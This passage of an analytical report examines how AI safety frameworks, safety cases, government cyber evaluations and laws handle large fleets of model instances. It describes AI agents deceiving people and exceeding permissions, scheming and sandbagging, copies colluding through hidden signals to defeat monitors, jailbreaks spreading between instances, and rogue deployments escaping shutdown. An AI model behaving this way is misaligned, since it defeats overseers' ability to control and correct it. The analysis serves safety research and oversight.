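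Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold", and Google concluded that the model had not reached either research level.

A natural way to check the automation test is to compare the AI labour it used with the amount the threshold permits. At the illustrative prices, eight hours of a researcher's time cost about $4,000, and an instance that runs day and night costs about $11 an hour. For the same money, an agent could therefore work for about 350 hours on a task that takes a person eight. Google allowed 32 hours, or about a tenth of that. More attempts might not have closed a substantial gap between the model's score and the alert threshold, particularly if the model failed for the same reason each time. As scores approach the threshold, though, the number of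 hours allowed could determine whether a model reaches it.

Google's conclusion about acceleration is weaker. It reasoned that a model that scored too low on RE-Bench to trigger the automation warning could not yet be speeding up AI progress substantially. METR objected to a similar step in Anthropic's February report, because AI can make researchers much faster before it can replace any of them. Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of researchers' work, so a model that fails there is unlikely to help much with the whole job. But a model that does poorly as a solo researcher might still save every engineer two hours a day. Evidence of Google's own pace of progress, which the framework allows, would have addressed acceleration more directly than the benchmark.

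Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found it more able to do so than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex, multi-step sabotage, and unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The inconsistency is less reassuring when many instances are running, because a rare success then has many chances to occur.

By October 2026, Google had broadened its approach to include a "holistic assessment" of the risks from AI research, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents alongside the assessment of its capability levels. The report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". These findings are consistent, since automating some steps may do little to speed up the research overall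 if people remain the bottleneck in the others.

The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He said that AI now helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that this has contributed to a faster launch schedule.

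His statement fits the first half of the acceleration level almost exactly, since Google has used AI to accelerate AI development. Whether it fits the second half is less clear, because more frequent launches could each be a smaller step, leaving the yearly rate of progress unchanged. Without a figure for "substantially", Google can credit AI with faster releases and also report no significant acceleration, and outsiders cannot tell which statement should count.

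### The other nine developers

The twelve frameworks that METR compared also include those of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have capability thresholds, so the three frameworks in which METR found none must be among these nine. Those three developers can't have a threshold that counts instances, and could consider the number of instances only when they assess a particular deployment.

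Some of these companies also influence how many instances of other companies' models exist. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers on which other developers' models run, and NVIDIA makes many of the chips. A capability threshold for their own models would not cover that influence.

xAI has had to deal with groups of agents as a feature of its product. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company credits the model with "multi-agent capabilities" and offers it in two modes, one of which is single-agent. The choice of mode can therefore affect how many instances work on a request. A score from the single-agent mode would not support an inability argument about the other mode, even though the underlying model has the same name.

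xAI assesses Grok 4.20 in the areas of malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. AI research is not a separate area, so the card has no heading where a reader would expect an estimate of what a large fleet of Grok instances could contribute to xAI's own progress.

### Many users, and many instances for one user

Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation all refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording brings in the number of users, though Google gives no figure for it. Expected harm usually means probability multiplied by damage, added up over everyone who might try. If A people attempt an attack, the model raises each one's chance of success by p, and a success does damage D, the additional expected harm is

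A × p × D

Suppose p is one in a thousand and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model then adds 100 expected deaths if there are ten would-be attackers, and 10,000 if there are 1,000. Each attacker gets the same help in both cases, but only the larger number of deaths might count as severe. A model could therefore stay below the threshold if Google offered it to a few vetted customers, but cross it if Google made it free to everyone.

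OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds describe the person or group that gets help, but not how many such people there are. Google DeepMind's wording is better in this respect, although the number is extremely hard to estimate. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

The move to expected harm may also have made the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons harder to reach. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached it. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the updated framework, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA. Google says the new method is better calibrated to real-world harm, and the company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

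Google says less about many instances that serve one user. Its weapons threshold refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which implies users who can afford only a modest number of instances. The cyberattack threshold doesn't limit the actor's resources, so it could cover a government running many instances in a data centre.

Google's analysis of cyberattacks estimates costs, so it could include an attacker's spending on any number of instances. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate.

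The tests that accompany this analysis give a less complete picture. An agent made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, enough to reach the alert threshold, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a complete attack. Google concluded from the second result that the model was below the critical level.

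An agent's failure at a challenge is more reassuring the more attempts it has made. If it fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it fails 200, the rate is probably below 1.5%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes, unless the target's defenders noticed the failed attempts and intervened.

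To assess manipulation, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, while others read flashcards with arguments about the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Multiplying such an effect by the number of users gives an estimate of a popular chatbot's total influence. The study can't measure how much many instances of the model could influence one person by posing as, for example, fifty strangers who agree with each other.

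## Whether safety case sketches assess one agent or the whole deployment

The frameworks described so far set thresholds for a company's models. A safety case is a more specific argument. Under the standard definition, which appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it must argue that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The number of instances is part of that environment. Yet most researchers who have sketched safety cases for AI use evidence from one agent at a time to draw a conclusion about a deployment that may run millions.

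In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) instead start with everything the developer plans to run and divide it into parts small enough to test, so they have to explain how the risks of the parts add up.

### From the macrosystem to its parts

Clymer and colleagues use the "macrosystem", a collection of AI models, ordinary software and people, as the unit of assessment. Their example consists of OpenAI's "millions of GPT-4 instances", the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the model. A macrosystem is broader than a fleet of instances of one model, since it can include several models. Including people makes sense because reviewers who can keep up with 1,000 instances may not keep up with a million.

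A developer builds the safety case in six steps:

1. It defines the macrosystem and the decision it wants to make, for example to let 1,000 test users talk to a chatbot.
2. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, because "won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to check. One item might be that the models' weights never leave the company's servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights.
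4. It divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one GPT-4 instance and the "watchdog" models that monitor its outputs.
5. It argues that no subsystem is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. It argues that subsystems are also unlikely to cause them by interacting.

The argument covers a limited period, the "deployment window", and the developer needs a new assessment to extend it. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the window. That limit applies to the whole macrosystem, so a company that doubles its number of instances has to cut the risk from each one by about half. The number of instances would naturally be stated in Step 1, although they don't list it among the details a developer must give. In practice, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this approach, since they assess the company's activities as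 a whole.

For step 5, a developer can argue that the AI is incapable of the harm (inability), that restrictions such as monitoring would stop it (control), that the AI would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers say it is safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues consider all four arguments largely unworkable for large groups of AI systems, so they give interactions a separate step.

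### A million small risks

The simplest way to add up the risks in step 5 is to give each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that one subsystem does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a deployment of 1,000 subsystems has a total risk of 0.1%. With a million subsystems, the risk is about 63%.

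To keep the total at 0.1% with a million subsystems, p would have to be about one in a billion. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low, because an evaluator would need about three billion trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

Clymer and colleagues regard rare failures as a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely. They propose redundancy, which carmakers use when they fit each wheel with its own brakes. If an agent and its two watchdogs each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. But watchdogs trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so the developer has to train them differently and check that their errors are independent.

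Independence between subsystems is just as doubtful, because instances of one model share its weaknesses. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one failure would drop from 63% to one in a million, but any failure would affect all million subsystems at once.

### Succeeding before getting caught

Clymer and colleagues reject the simple formula for several reasons but develop only one, that developers can learn from failed attempts. A company that caught an AI system trying to copy its weights to an outside server would watch all similar systems more closely or turn them off.

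They work through an extreme version of this policy, in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after one clear and competent attempt, until an evaluator approves the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches that attempt or any other. Each attempt can succeed, get caught or fail unnoticed, and after an unnoticed failure there can be another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

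P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of getting caught, and an 80% chance of failing unnoticed. The chance of success is 1% on the first attempt, 0.8 × 1% on the second, 0.8 × 0.8 × 1% on the third, and so on. These add up to 5%.

The risk from attempts made one at a time never exceeds 5%, however many subsystems there are. This is far lower than 63%, but it depends entirely on the shutdown. If the company kept its systems running after each capture and the attempts continued, one would eventually succeed.

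The size of the fleet still affects whether any attempt occurs, so Clymer and colleagues also estimate the probability of at least one competent attempt. If each of a million instances has a one-in-a-million chance of making one, that probability is 63%. Multiplying it by 5% gives a risk of about 3%. This is somewhat too high, because a deployment with only one or two attempts would not reach the full 5%. Allowing for that lowers the risk to about 0.9%, still nine times the 0.1% limit.

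Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent either, because an AI system that fails without getting caught may learn something about the developer's defences. They suggest letting the system make a generous number of failed practice attempts before evaluators measure its success rate. If practice raised the chance of success from 1% to 5% and the chance of getting caught stayed at 19%, the overall risk would rise from 5% to 21%. In a fleet, this effect depends on whether instances can share what they learn. An instance that starts with a fresh context has no information about earlier failures unless others have left it notes, as OpenAI's agents did for each other in July 2026.

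Instances in a large fleet can also make attempts at the same time, which the formula does not cover. The figures below use the same 1% and 19%, but assume that independent attempts come in groups and that the developer can react only after a whole group has finished.

| Attempts in each group | Chance that one succeeds before the developer shuts everything down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 11% |
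| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

With groups of 100, the shutdown policy hardly helps, because the first group has a 63% chance of success. A safety case that relies on shutdown therefore needs to show how many attempts could happen before the shutdown takes effect. That number depends on the size of the fleet and the speed of the response.

### Harm that needs many subsystems

Clymer and colleagues treat simultaneous misbehaviour as part of step 6, which has three stages. In the first, the developer identifies harmful strategies that are easier for a group of subsystems than for a single one. Broadly, a group might act faster than the developer can respond, exploit society's dependence on AI-run services, or pool its intelligence on a problem that no member could solve alone.

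The developer then estimates whether its AI systems could carry out such a strategy. Clymer and colleagues admit that standard capability evaluations may become impractical with thousands of systems. For example, they say it would be challenging to fine-tune 1,000 systems to work together to seize control of a mock AI company.

A safety case could instead estimate whether the systems could communicate enough without the developer noticing, since many group strategies need a signal to begin. If a plan takes 200 secret messages and the monitor has a 2% chance of catching each one, the chance that all 200 get through is less than 2%. A larger conspiracy usually needs more messages, which makes it more likely to be detected. The argument is weaker for instances of a single model, because they might all react in the same way to a public event without exchanging any messages.

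The other substitute is to measure the returns to pooling intelligence. The developer gives a research problem to 10 instances, then 100, then 1,000, and measures how the quality of the work changes. Suppose the scores are 40, 50 and 60, and experts consider a score of 80 dangerous. Each tenfold increase has added 10 points, so if that trend continued, 100,000 instances would reach 80.

Extending the trend that far is risky because coordination problems could flatten the curve and specialisation could steepen it. Three points on a curve still provide much more information about a fleet than one score for one instance. The objection that such tests are impractical is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, so a large developer has enough computing power to test 1,000. Designing a safe task that needs 1,000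 agents, and grading the result, is probably harder now than finding the computing power.

The systems might also deliberately underperform as their numbers grow. Clymer and colleagues think developers could detect egregious cases by examining a random sample of outputs. Sampling should work if many instances underperform, but it could easily miss a few that withhold the decisive step.

Finally, the developer predicts whether the systems would act together if they could. Clymer and colleagues suggest listing the possible causes of widespread misbehaviour and ruling out each one. For example, many systems might be pretending to share their developer's goals while they wait for an opportunity to misbehave. Developers could in principle rule this out by examining a sample of the systems. Generalising from a sample is unusually strong evidence when the systems are instances of one model, because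 they share the same weights, although different contexts can still make them behave differently.

Identical weights make a fleet more vulnerable to jailbreaks that spread from one AI system to another. If each affected instance passed the jailbreak to one new instance every minute, the number affected would double each minute and exceed a million after 20 minutes. A developer could argue that it restricts communication, can quarantine affected systems, or uses systems with different vulnerabilities. It could hardly make the last argument about a fleet, because every instance runs the same model.

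### Three sketches that start from tests

Other researchers begin with the evaluations that developers already run. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. Buhl and colleagues illustrate their four-part structure for safety cases, described earlier, with a chatbot open to the public.

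| Sketch | Top claim | Assumed deployment | What evaluators test | Step that would have to cover a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Left for the developer to specify | Security exercises, by the AI alone or with a person | From one attacker's skill to the total risk |
| Balesni and colleagues | "The agent" poses no unacceptable risk for one year | Use by a limited number of staff | Simulated attacks by the agent against its monitors | From one attack to a year of use |
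| Buhl and colleagues | The yearly chance of a mass-casualty event is below one in ten million | Anyone with a free account | Whether the model crosses set capability limits | From the model's abilities to the whole service |

None of the three sketches specifies how many instances will run. Each therefore includes a step, usually unstated, that extends a result about a single agent or user to the entire deployment.

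### More attacks by equally skilled attackers

Goemans and colleagues divide their top claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They separate conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the safety case or withdraw the system. For conventional attacks, they describe scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target.

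The main example is a technically minded person who knows little about cybersecurity and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The AI system gives this person *uplift* if it raises their performance to the level of a more skilled type of attacker, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of experience. Evaluators measure this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. If the AI system can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

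Goemans and colleagues want tests to reflect the attacker's realistic computing budget. They don't derive a number of instances from it, but an evaluator could. The non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while a well-resourced state may spend up to $1 billion on an operation over several years. At the illustrative price of $100,000 a year for an instance, $1,000 buys about 88 hours of work from one instance, or less than an hour from each of 100. A moderately resourced state with $10 million could run 100 instances for a year.

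A test of a single agent with a reasonable budget may therefore be about right for an amateur attacker. The argument is much weaker for all attackers taken together. A criminal who already has an apprentice's skills might attack ten targets a month alone and 1,000 with many instances. The AI system hasn't raised anyone to a higher skill level, so it has provided no uplift by the template's definition, but there are 100 times as many attacks.

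Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for future work on how AI might enable "larger-scale or more frequent attacks", and on AI systems that act without a human attacker. The gap also weakens one of their shortcuts, which is to test the scenarios that need the least sophisticated abilities and, if the model fails, infer that harder ones are unlikely. This is a sensible way to rule out attacks that need more skill, but not attacks that depend on volume, because an attack that takes little skill may become a serious danger only when thousands of instances repeat it.

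Adding up scenarios raises a similar difficulty. In explaining how to divide a claim, Goemans and colleagues assume that if each risk is acceptable, the total is too. But if 50 independent scenarios each had a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%. For a full safety case covering several kinds of danger, they make this assumption an explicit claim that the developer has to support, probably with assessments by governments or other outsiders.

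### One agent and its monitors

Balesni and colleagues organise their argument around a product of three probabilities:

P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can try to show that any of the three is low, though Balesni and colleagues don't think anyone can yet rely mainly on the second.

They illustrate the method with a hypothetical agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. They examine the danger that it might secretly corrupt the data and so influence future models.

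In this invented example, the developer can't use an inability argument because the agent does well on most tests of whether it can reason about scheming. When evaluators tell it to carry out the attack in a simulation, it also succeeds about half the time. The developer therefore has to rely on control. One team designs safeguards, another tries to defeat them, and a judge decides whether the attacks are fair and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

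The first set of safeguards uses a weaker model as a monitor, and the agent gets past it. The second uses another copy of the agent's own model, but the attacking team controls both copies and defeats the safeguards by making the copies cooperate through hidden signals. The sketch therefore considers instances working together, but only two of them. The third set adds a detector that reads the agent's internal activity, and the judge accepts it.

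With these safeguards, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the rest. Overall, about 1.5% get through:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495

Half of those fail because of the agent's own mistakes, leaving about a 0.75% chance of success per attack.

The top claim, though, covers a year, during which the agent could attack more than once. Balesni and colleagues address this with a promise that the company will shut the agent down as soon as it catches an attack, and then investigate all the data the agent has produced. This works well for one agent under the formula that Clymer and colleagues use. Each attack has a 0.75% chance of succeeding and about a 98.5% chance of being caught, so the total risk from any number of successive attacks is still only about 0.75%.

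The step is much less secure for a fleet. If 100 instances each made an independent attack before the company could react, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 53%. The chance of harm would be lower in this example, because the investigation might find the corrupted data before it did any damage, but an investigation could not prevent immediate harm.

A larger fleet could also strain the human reviewers. In the first version of the safeguards, people check the most suspicious 0.5% of outputs, which is 50 a day if the agents produce 10,000 and 5,000 a day if they produce a million. If a tenth of all outputs were attacks, the reviewers would check at most one attack in 20. They would almost certainly catch something and order a shutdown, but the other attacks would already have passed the monitor.

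To support the main argument, the developer puts the agent through 1,000 "honeypots", staged situations that would tempt a scheming agent to reveal itself. Balesni and colleagues warn that such an agent might misbehave at only one real opportunity in 10,000, and that this could go unnoticed because deployment lasts longer than testing. Such an agent has only about a 10% chance of revealing itself in 1,000 tests. A fleet of these agents that met 100,000 opportunities a day would misbehave about ten times daily. So even in a deployment of a few hours, a large fleet can meet far more opportunities to misbehave than the test included.

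Balesni and colleagues also say that some abilities might appear only when a model is widely deployed and interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. They call the mismatch between tests and real deployment an inherent limitation of evaluations, but say that larger and more varied sets of tasks could reduce it.

### A yearly limit for a public chatbot

In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues require the system to have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This limit covers the whole service, so in principle it already accounts for every instance. If a million instances ran all year and their risks were independent, each could contribute only about a one-in-ten-trillion chance per year.

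Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the argument has to depend on the model being almost completely unable to do the task. Inability arguments are attractive for a service that anyone can use because, if an instance has no chance of doing something, a million separate attempts will also fail. A developer can make the claim more credible by showing what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety, for example that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

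The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also includes a buffer for the improvements they expect from a year of better prompts and scaffolds. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. Since a scaffold can run several instances at once, the buffer might cover some of the gains from instances working together, but only if the developer considered them when setting it.

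Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should specify which changes to the deployment would require updating it, and give wider access as an example. Wider access usually means more instances, but the number of instances can also grow without new users, for example if a company gives its existing 1,000 customers agents that each start 20 helpers. In a footnote, they add that a safety case may need separate arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use, which they leave aside to focus on capabilities.

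### When one agent's failure is evidence about a fleet

An inability argument that holds for a million instances working separately can still fail for a hundred working together. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an instance has a 50% chance of completing each. One instance would complete all ten in a single try about 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who ran the test a few times would probably conclude that the model can't do the project.

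If 100 instances of the model each try the whole project separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%. But if someone assigns ten of those instances to each of the ten parts and keeps the best attempt at each, every part has a 99.9% chance of completion, and the chance of completing all ten is about 99%.

The second arrangement works only if the project divides into separate parts and somebody can recognise a successful attempt at each. Many projects don't meet those conditions. For projects that do, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n badly underestimates what a fleet can do if p comes from testing one agent on the whole project.

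The example also suggests that the inference is sound if an instance fails at an essential part of the project even after many attempts and with plenty of help. Assigning more instances to that part should then not help much. Clymer and colleagues already recommend testing component tasks to measure the margin of safety. For a claim about a fleet, the results of those tests matter more than the score on the whole project.

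Some safety cases do not depend on inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates and includes comparative arguments, such as that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. One of its examples is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

Comparing average error rates can hide an effect of running many instances. Suppose 100 officials each misjudge 2% of bids, but make different mistakes. A company that one official wrongly rejects may do better with the next. If 100 instances of one model also misjudge 2% of bids, they may wrongly reject the same kind of company every time. The average error rate is the same, but those companies could lose nearly all their public contracts.

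Lee and colleagues also argue that developers must keep updating an AI system's safety case, because the system's behaviour can change with its prompts, scaffolds and setting, or when a supplier updates the underlying model. By the same reasoning, rapid growth in the number of instances should prompt a review even if the model stays the same.

Such growth is easier to justify in stages. Clymer and colleagues consider the "amplification" argument, that a trustworthy AI system stays trustworthy when a developer makes it moderately faster or runs more copies of it. They compare this to a person consulting a few copies of themselves. They expect the claim to hold only up to a point, so they would increase speed or numbers gradually and repeat the safety argument at every stage. Gradual expansion gives a developer time to notice when scattered failures become more common. It protects much less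 against instances that behave well at each earlier stage and then misbehave together, because, as Clymer and colleagues warn, there might be no earlier failures to notice.

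## Government tests, independent assessments and laws

Developers choose what their own safety cases cover, but outside assessors can choose a different scope. In early 2026, METR assessed the agents at work inside four companies instead of assessing a single model. Government testers still mostly report on one model at a time. In the evaluations described here, they state how many tokens a model could use and usually how often it tried a task, but not how many agents took part. European rules direct developers to consider the dangers of running copies of a model in parallel, while three American states largely leave that to the developers' own frameworks.

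### Attempts, tokens and tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test how well AI models can hack into computer systems. The figures below come from three evaluations they published in 2026.

| Model and test | Attempts | Token limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, expert-level hacking exercises | 5 per task | 50 million | 73% success |
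| Claude Mythos Preview, simulated network attack | 10 | 100 million | 3 complete attacks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, difficult hacking exercises | Not given | 1 million (weighted) | 32% solved |
| Kimi K3, simulated network attack | 10 | 100 million | 1 complete attack |

The network attack test, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test and completed 22 steps on average. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.

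CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with a standard "ReAct" agent, a program in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It kept token budgets and agent software the same across models to compare them fairly. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

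None of the three reports gives the number of agents. Readers have to assume one agent per attempt, which is the natural reading, particularly for a ReAct agent. The omission matters less if the token limit also covers any helpers the agent starts, because the total effort is then capped however the agent divides it. CAISI has separately suggested that evaluators standardise their expectations about what agents may use in each benchmark. Such a standard could include the number of agents.

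Three successes in ten attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten. That rise alone could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the older version had never finished.

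### When the budget decides the result

AISI tracks models' progress by estimating the length of task they complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that this limit and its simple agent software make its results underestimates of what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length.

AISI has six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Within the token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but was not fully reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. An evaluator making an inability argument from only the limited runs could have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability.

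The token limit makes sense for measuring a trend, since a test that every model passes can't show which is improving fastest. But results under that limit are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. Even on the network attack, where the limit was 40 times higher, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the higher limit.

None of these limits is set in money, but CAISI lists token prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the highest price, $3.48 per million output tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $348. Twenty hours of human work at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. Anthropic's research threshold uses a ratio of five times the human cost, which here would be $10,000. An attacker could pay for at least 28 full attempts with that amount.

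Suppose a model had DeepSeek's prices and Kimi K3's measured success rate of one in ten. If its attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 28 succeeded would be

1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 95%

A model that looks unreliable when models are compared on single attempts might be quite reliable within a threshold's cost limit. Against real defenders, later attempts would be less likely to succeed, because the first few failures would probably alert them.

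When a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can rely on its developer to limit the number of attempts. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days of the joint test. After a release, anyone with enough chips can run many instances of the model, and the developer can't shut them down.

### Ten attempts and ten agents sharing a task

Repeated attempts measure how often one agent or one group can do the whole task from the beginning. Agents that share a task can do much better, as in the earlier example of a ten-part project.

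The network attack roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose Mythos Preview has the same chance of getting past each of the 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about a 96.3% chance of passing each step, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. This crude model implies an average of about 18 completed steps, not far from the 22 that AISI measured.

If two agents each try the whole attack separately, the chance that at least one finishes is

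1 − 0.7² = 51%

If they instead work on each step together and move on as soon as either succeeds, a step defeats them only when both fail. The chance of that is 0.037², or about 0.14%, so the chance of completing all 32 steps is

(1 − 0.0014)³² ≈ 96%

The two agents do better in the second case because a failure by one no longer wastes all its earlier work, not because they are more skilled.

This assumes that the agents fail independently, but instances of one model may not. The older version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment. Extra instances might have got stuck in the same place. The steps also have to be done in order, so a hundred agents would not finish a hundred times sooner, although they could search the network's machines at the same time.

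None of the three evaluations describes agents sharing a task in this way, so they provide stronger evidence about an attacker who runs a model repeatedly than about one who organises many instances into a team.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, not with each model release.

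Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four.

METR assessed the danger of a *rogue deployment*, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It asked whether the agents had the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

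METR assessed the means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

The evidence on motive came partly from incidents that companies had published or reported privately to METR. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour.

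METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one "of significant scale" from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

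METR reached different conclusions for small and large groups of agents. Larger rogue groups are harder to hide partly because random checks are more likely to find a member. For example, if a company closely examined a random 1% of its agents, it would have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of ten rogue agents, and over a 99.9% chance if there were 1,000. METR's summary does not give numbers for "small" or "significant scale", so it is hard to say how close the agents were to the more dangerous case.

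Assessing the whole company is a better way to address the risk of a rogue deployment than assessing a single model. A rogue deployment could include instances of several models, and its chances depend on what the company lets agents access and how closely it watches them. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a test at release would come too late to address the risk from that use. METR similarly argues that periodic company-level assessment "appears much more promising" for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model when it becomes public.

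However, the published conclusion covers the industry as a whole. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the public cannot tell from this conclusion whether one of them was in a much worse position than the others. Any company could also have left the exercise without any public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions.

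In the public report's favour, the companies had no right to approve it, and METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress also took the company as the unit of assessment, but it covered only Anthropic and addressed a different question.

### What legislators count

Laws could require all large developers, not just those that volunteer, to report how many instances of their models they run. The main European and American rules refer to scale in different ways, but none of the provisions below requires a developer to publish that number.

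| Law or code | Operative phrase | Must a developer consider how many instances run? | Must it disclose the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, criteria for systemic risk | "level of autonomy and scalability" | No, the Commission considers scalability and user numbers | Not under these criteria |
| EU Code of Practice | "parallelisation" | In effect, as a possible source of risk | No, but it must describe how it expects the model to be used |
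| California's SB 53 | "single incident involving a frontier model" | Only indirectly, when assessing internal use | Not in its published reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Only indirectly, as in California | Not in its published reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Only indirectly, with an annual audit from 2028 | Not in its published reports |

### Users and parallel running in European law

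The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (EY, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and its number of registered end-users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

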